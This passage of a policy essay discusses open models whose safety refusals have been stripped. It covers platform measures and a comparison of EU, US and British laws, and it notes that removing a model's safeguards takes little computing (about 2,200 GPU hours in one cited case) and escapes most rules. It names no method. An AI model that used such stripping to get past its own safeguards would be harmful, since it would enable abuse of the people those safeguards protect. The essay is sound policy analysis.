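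Takedown works best against tools with a single abusive purpose. A model trained to produce pictures of a particular woman without her consent has no legitimate users, and most people looking for it will not try hard to find another copy. Copies spread, so a platform that removes one file should also look for compressed versions and merges made from it. Removing general-purpose models whose refusals have been trained or edited out is harder to justify, because safety researchers use them, official versions of some models refuse very little anyway, and determined users can find copies elsewhere.

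Gated access requires users to log in, accept conditions and sometimes wait for approval before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, the uploader decides whether to gate a model, and someone who has just removed a model's safeguards has no reason to. The platform could require gates for certain kinds of model. A determined person would give a false name or wait for a copy to appear elsewhere, but a gate would deter some people acting on impulse and leave a record that might help investigators, while delaying researchers by a few minutes.

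Labels are the cheapest measure, and they help a different group: companies looking for a model to build on. These companies need to know whether somebody has removed a model's safeguards, and a clear, standard label would show them. The same label would also help people who want a model without safeguards to find one. A platform can reduce that problem by showing the label on the model's page but leaving labelled models out of its recommendations and rankings.

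A platform has the most control over a model when it runs the model itself. AI Forensics found that output filters are rare on Hugging Face's image-editing demonstrations. Adding them would not restrict anyone's access to model files, so it is a better first step than any new rule about downloads.

### Which laws reach whom

At least four parties may be involved when a stripped model causes harm: the original developer, the person who stripped it, the host that distributed or ran it, and the user.

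On release, the EU's AI Act deals mainly with developers. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and companies building on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

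A person who modifies a model can also become its provider, with duties of their own. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at one third of the computing that went into the original. Where nobody outside the developer knows that figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anthropic's removal of GLM-5.3's refusals took 2,200 GPU hours. If each GPU managed 10¹⁵ calculations a second without a pause, that comes to

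2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹,

which is about 400 times too little. The rule makes sense for companies that add major new abilities to a model. But stripping a model takes so little computing that the person who does it will practically never count as a provider.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same gap. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The law makes no exception for open weights, so it covers a large company that publishes them, but not a hobbyist who later modifies them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

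American federal policy has been moving in two directions. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. CPPPE's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that by May 2026, after Mythos, the administration was proposing compulsory vetting before release, modelled on drug approval. In August, Axios reported that the administration also seemed to be considering rules for open models. Vetting would give the government a say before weights are published, a step that cannot be reversed. It would also give a few officials the kind of control over AI that advocates of openness fear, and it would not by itself stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights.

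The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover the models that produce the images.

Britain has targeted the tools used to make abusive images. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material. Because the offence includes adapting, it covers a person who fine-tunes an ordinary open model for that purpose. The government later added a provision allowing authorised testers to check whether models can produce such material, which developers could not otherwise do without risking committing a crime. In December 2025, it said it would also ban tools for making fake nudes of adults. A separate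 law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one.

| Law | Original developer | Person who strips or adapts the model | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with lighter duties for many open models | Hardly ever | Not for storing model files | Professional users in some cases, not private ones |
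| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Yes, if large enough | No | No | No |
| US Take It Down Act | No | No | Platforms that show the images | Yes, for publishing images |
| British offence on child abuse image tools | Only for a tool designed for abuse | Yes | Possibly, for supplying the tool | Yes, for possessing it |
| British offence on intimate images of adults | No | No | No | Yes, for creating or requesting images |

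None of these laws clearly applies to someone who removes the refusals from a general-purpose VLM and uploads the result. Closing that gap with a general ban on removing safeguards would be a mistake, because OpenAI, Anthropic and many academic researchers remove them to find out how dangerous a model could become, and the release test described above depends on this. A ban would also be hard to enforce against anonymous accounts in other countries. The British offence is a better example to follow because it depends on what the tool was made for. A similar rule could cover people who remove a VLM's safeguards and market it for stalking or fraud, without covering those who do so for testing.
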